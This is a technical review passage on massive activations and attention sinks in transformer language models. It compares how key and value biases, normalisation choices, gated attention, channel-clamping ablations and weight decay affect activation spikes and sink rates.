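LLaMA-2-7B depends on its massive activations, since zeroing four of them ruins the model. A model trained differently might not need them. Researchers test this by changing the architecture or training recipe before training and comparing the result with an ordinary model. Several models trained this way predict text as well as ordinary ones, although their largest activation is about 20 to 40 times smaller. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for language modelling, but many of these models still have attention sinks.

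### Explicit keys and values

Sun, Chen and colleagues noticed that in LLaMA-2-7B, the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to every later token's attention output. They suspected that the model uses these tokens to build a constant, so they gave each head one directly, in the form of a learnable key k′ and a learnable value v′:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{pmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

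"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learnable sink token at the start of every text, and one had extra learnable keys and values in its attention layers. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. The paper reports this as perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would correspond to a more plausible perplexity of about 21.

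Massive activations appeared in the first two models. In the third, the largest activations grew only gradually with depth. Even in the first layer, the third model gave most of its attention to the extra key, so this key was the attention sink instead of a token in the text.

Three other kinds of bias did not prevent massive activations:

- Fixing k′ and v′ at zero, which lets a head attend to nothing. *From Attention to Activation* used the same modification and also found high kurtosis when it trained with Adam.
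- Adding one learnable coordinate to every query and key.
- Adding a constant v′ to each head's output without changing the attention weights.

In the successful version, unlike the last one, each token's attention weight controls how much of v′ it receives. This control may be why the constant is useful.

A dedicated token can at least give massive activations a fixed position, so an analyst can drop that token's row of activations. DINOv2-reg is a family of image models with four extra "register" tokens, and in its largest model, all the massive activations are in one register. Replacing every register's features with their averages left that model's accuracy unchanged at 87.0%.

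### Changing the normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested more designs at a larger scale. Their baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 channels, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. (The listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion.) Each variant changes one part of this setup. They measure the sink rate with the usual threshold of 0.3 on 64-token texts, but count a sink at any token in the first half of the text.

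| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| On queries and keys, and after each block | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The second design, sandwich normalisation, applies RMSNorm to a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Without the learned gain, the normalised output has length 64, so a block can add at most 64 to any entry. Reaching 520 would take more than eight blocks or a large gain. Large gains may explain why Gemma-2-2B peaks at 2,992 even though it also normalises block outputs.

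The third design normalises the queries and keys instead of the whole input to each block. Its activations peak at only 92, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from this that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that, without input normalisation, a spike would reach the values and the feed-forward block at full size, where it could do damage. The design follows Olmo 3, an open model family. An older member, OLMo-2-7B, was the only one of 18 models in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations.

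DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function of each entry, so one large entry can't shrink the rest of its row. The model trained with it had the highest sink rate of the four, and its sink was still the first token.

Changing the feed-forward block also separated massive activations from attention sinks. The purely linear and attention-only designs had sink rates of 59% and 74%, although their largest activations stayed below 700. Their perplexities were worse, at 12.5 and 10.8. The tables don't include variation between random seeds, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in perplexity may be noise.

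### Smaller heads and longer contexts

Two other changes reduced the sink rate but had opposite effects on the spikes.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (head dimension 128, loss on positions 1–4,096) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss on positions 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
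| Loss on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss on positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| Loss on positions 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Smaller heads reduced both spikes and sinks, but they also reduced the model's attention capacity. When total capacity was kept the same by using 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink rate was 11.0%, the largest activation was 1,205 and the perplexity was 10.7.

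Computing the loss only from position 1,024 onwards reduced the sink rate to 13.0% but made the largest activation ten times larger, so a low sink rate does not guarantee small activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads to focus on nearby tokens when the context is short. But they measured the sink rate on 64-token texts, and the loss never covered those positions in the long-context models. The same heads might still form sinks later in a text.

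### Gated attention

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A value near 0 turns the head off without directing its attention to a sink.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues tested gates in a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin summarise the results in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). With a separate gate for each head, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the mean largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate score, the activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

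Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One per token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
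| Dependent only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The 31.2% here is a share of heads, while the 30.1% above is a share of attention, so their closeness is a coincidence. Both studies found that a shared gate removed most of the spikes but left many of the sinks. Only gates that respond to the context and differ between heads or channels removed both spikes and sinks. This supports the view that a sink acts as an implicit gate for its head.

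Rizwan and colleagues also ran a pilot study, training models of about one million parameters for 1,500 steps on 96-token sequences. Over three seeds, gating reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 74.9 to 36.2. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the ungated runs alone ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so Rizwan and colleagues call the effect on sinks inconclusive. They suggest that training was too short for the gates to learn to close. The gates averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

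The pilot is weak evidence about massive activations, since the average maximum was below 100 even without gates. Its largest effect came from computing the loss on only the final answer instead of every position, which reduced the first token's share of attention to 4.9% and the average maximum to 26.2. Retrieval accuracy stayed at about 33%, not far above the 25% that a model could reach by returning any value in the context. As in the long-context runs, the loss did not cover most of the positions used to measure the sink.

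### Do sinks depend on spikes?

The normalisation experiments show that a model can learn to form attention sinks without massive activations. A model that has both may still use the massive activations to produce its sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues argued that massive activations draw attention to their tokens, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the overlap between massive activations and sinks as a side effect of normalising before each block.

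Li tested three trained models by clamping their three largest spike channels after every layer, either to zero or to the channel's median in that layer.

| Model | First token's attention, before | After | Loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The sink disappeared only in Llama-3-8B. In that model, the attention it had received spread over many tokens, while each token's attention to itself and to the previous token barely changed. Clamping random channels instead raised the loss by at most 0.18.

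Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and the other two models use LayerNorm. The models also encode positions differently and vary in size and training data, so comparing the three can't isolate the cause. The sample was also small, at eight sequences.

In Pythia-410M, the sink survived when channels 130, 357 and 966 were set to zero, and other large channels probably don't explain why. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) identifies the same three channels and finds that they hold 99% of the sink token's squared length by the end of training. Setting them to zero would therefore shorten the row to about a tenth of its length. The sink in this model seems to depend on something other than a long row.

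The rise in loss needs a separate explanation, because GPT-2 and Pythia-410M got much worse while keeping their sinks. Li clamped the channels for all tokens, which removes any ordinary information those channels carry. Clamping also changes how much normalisation scales the remaining entries of the spike row.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), an ICML paper, proposes that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the others. The theory is meant to explain why key and value biases, gates and normalisation layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving the sinks.

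An intervention in the same paper supports this division. When massive activations were completely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could restore the sinks. This makes sense if massive activations keep the sink token from adding its content to every other token, because a sink token with no value vector adds nothing.

The theory fits the normalisation experiments well. With explicit biases, the sink remains only as an extra key. The claim about gates is harder to reconcile with the experiments. It fits the shared gate better than the gates that differ between heads or channels, which removed nearly all the sinks.

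Another account reverses the direction of cause. As McClendon and colleagues summarise it, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) starts from the gradients that training sends backwards through the model. Every token that attends to the sink sends a gradient back to it, so the sink token accumulates a large one. RMSNorm reduces that gradient when the token's row is long:

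$$\lVert g_x\rVert\le\frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\,\lVert g_y\rVert}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}.$$

Here x is the token's row, $g_y$ and $g_x$ are the gradients before and after they pass back through the normalisation, γ is the learned gain, and rms(x) is the root-mean-square size of the row's entries. A massive activation increases rms(x) and so protects the token from large gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao also weakened the gradients that flow through the value vectors, which suppressed the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place.

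These accounts can all be partly right. Sinks may encourage spikes to form during training, and some models, such as Llama-3-8B, may then learn to use the spikes to recognise the sink.

### How spikes form during training

McClendon and colleagues trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters and examined checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. They found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, strongly affects the size of the spikes.

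Their explanation is a balance between growth and decay. Let m be the size of a spike, λ the weight-decay coefficient, and G the fractional rate at which the optimiser's updates enlarge the weights that write the spike. The spike grows while G exceeds λ and peaks when the two are equal. If G falls in proportion to 1/m², then

$$\frac{c}{m_{\text{peak}}^2}=\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/2}.$$

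They inferred the 1/m² law from the measured peaks, so the peaks' close fit to it isn't an independent test. Halving the weight decay would make the peak about 41% larger. With no weight decay, they saw no peak during training.

Two results from the larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues also do not support the idea that larger spikes produce more sinks. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the sink rate to 33.8%. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens reduced the largest activation to 1,848 but raised the sink rate to 63.3%.

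The balance explains the rise and the peak but not the later decline. In the 51-million-parameter model, the spike shrank while the weights that write it kept growing. The published ratios imply that the spike was only about 45 when this decline began, so the result is more about unusually large channels than massive activations in the strict sense.

The optimiser also matters. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients were too weak to maintain the large channels against weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough. McClendon and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues (2025), who replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Changing the optimiser may therefore be another way to avoid large activations, even at a useful scale.

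The spike channels depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M had no top-three channel in common, so a list of spike channels from one run can't be reused for another. The sink token's row also becomes sparse only gradually during training. Its three main channels held 55% of its squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. PCP may therefore separate the spikes much less cleanly at an early checkpoint, even if the token already has an unusually long row.

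### What remains for a low-rank analysis

Some current open-weight models use these designs. Rizwan and colleagues describe one, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated attention and 69 use linear attention, which stores a fixed-size summary instead of every key and value. The model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or spikes. Peaks are lower in some other recent models, such as the three Qwen3.5 checkpoints that did not meet the criterion for massive activations.

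A smaller spike can still be harmful. The table below gives a lower bound on the top-component share $p_1$ in a model with 4,096 channels, when one entry has the size in the first column and all the others have a typical size of 0.5.

| Largest activation | 100 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3,818 (baseline) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 520 (sandwich normalisation) | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 153 (DynamicTanh) | 0.19 | 0.006 |
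| 92 (normalised queries and keys) | 0.09 | 0.002 |

An entry of 520 would still dominate a short text. The true shares may be lower, because sandwich normalisation can make ordinary entries larger than 0.5, and the published results give maxima but not medians.

Outlier features can also remain in models without massive activations. MAE ViT-L, an image model, has no massive activations, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found that its channel 927 is large on every token. Like channel 667 in XLNet, such a channel can dominate the uncentred spectrum and concentrate the first right singular vector in that channel, so removing spikes doesn't guarantee an incoherent L.

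The effect on attention matrices depends on the design:

- With DynamicTanh or sandwich normalisation, the sink column remains and can still dominate a low-rank fit.
- With explicit keys, the sink is an extra column that the analyst can drop. The remaining rows then sum to less than one, which preserves the information about how active the head is.
- With separate gates for each head, most sink columns disappear, but the attention matrix no longer shows whether a head is active. An analyst who ignores the gate will give an idle head's pattern as much weight as an active one's.

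Neither Sun, Chen and colleagues nor Sun, Canziani and colleagues report singular values for the models they trained. The closest measurement comes from the ablation in the already trained LLaMA-3-8B, where removing the long first row raised the entropy but apparently left it far below its maximum.

Models trained without massive activations would allow a cleaner test of whether the compression valley is useful, because they work normally, whereas ablation can damage the middle layers. If entropy still dips halfway through such a model, the dip can't be caused by a first-token vector with a very large norm. If the dip disappears but the middle layers still give the best embeddings, compression probably isn't what makes those embeddings good.
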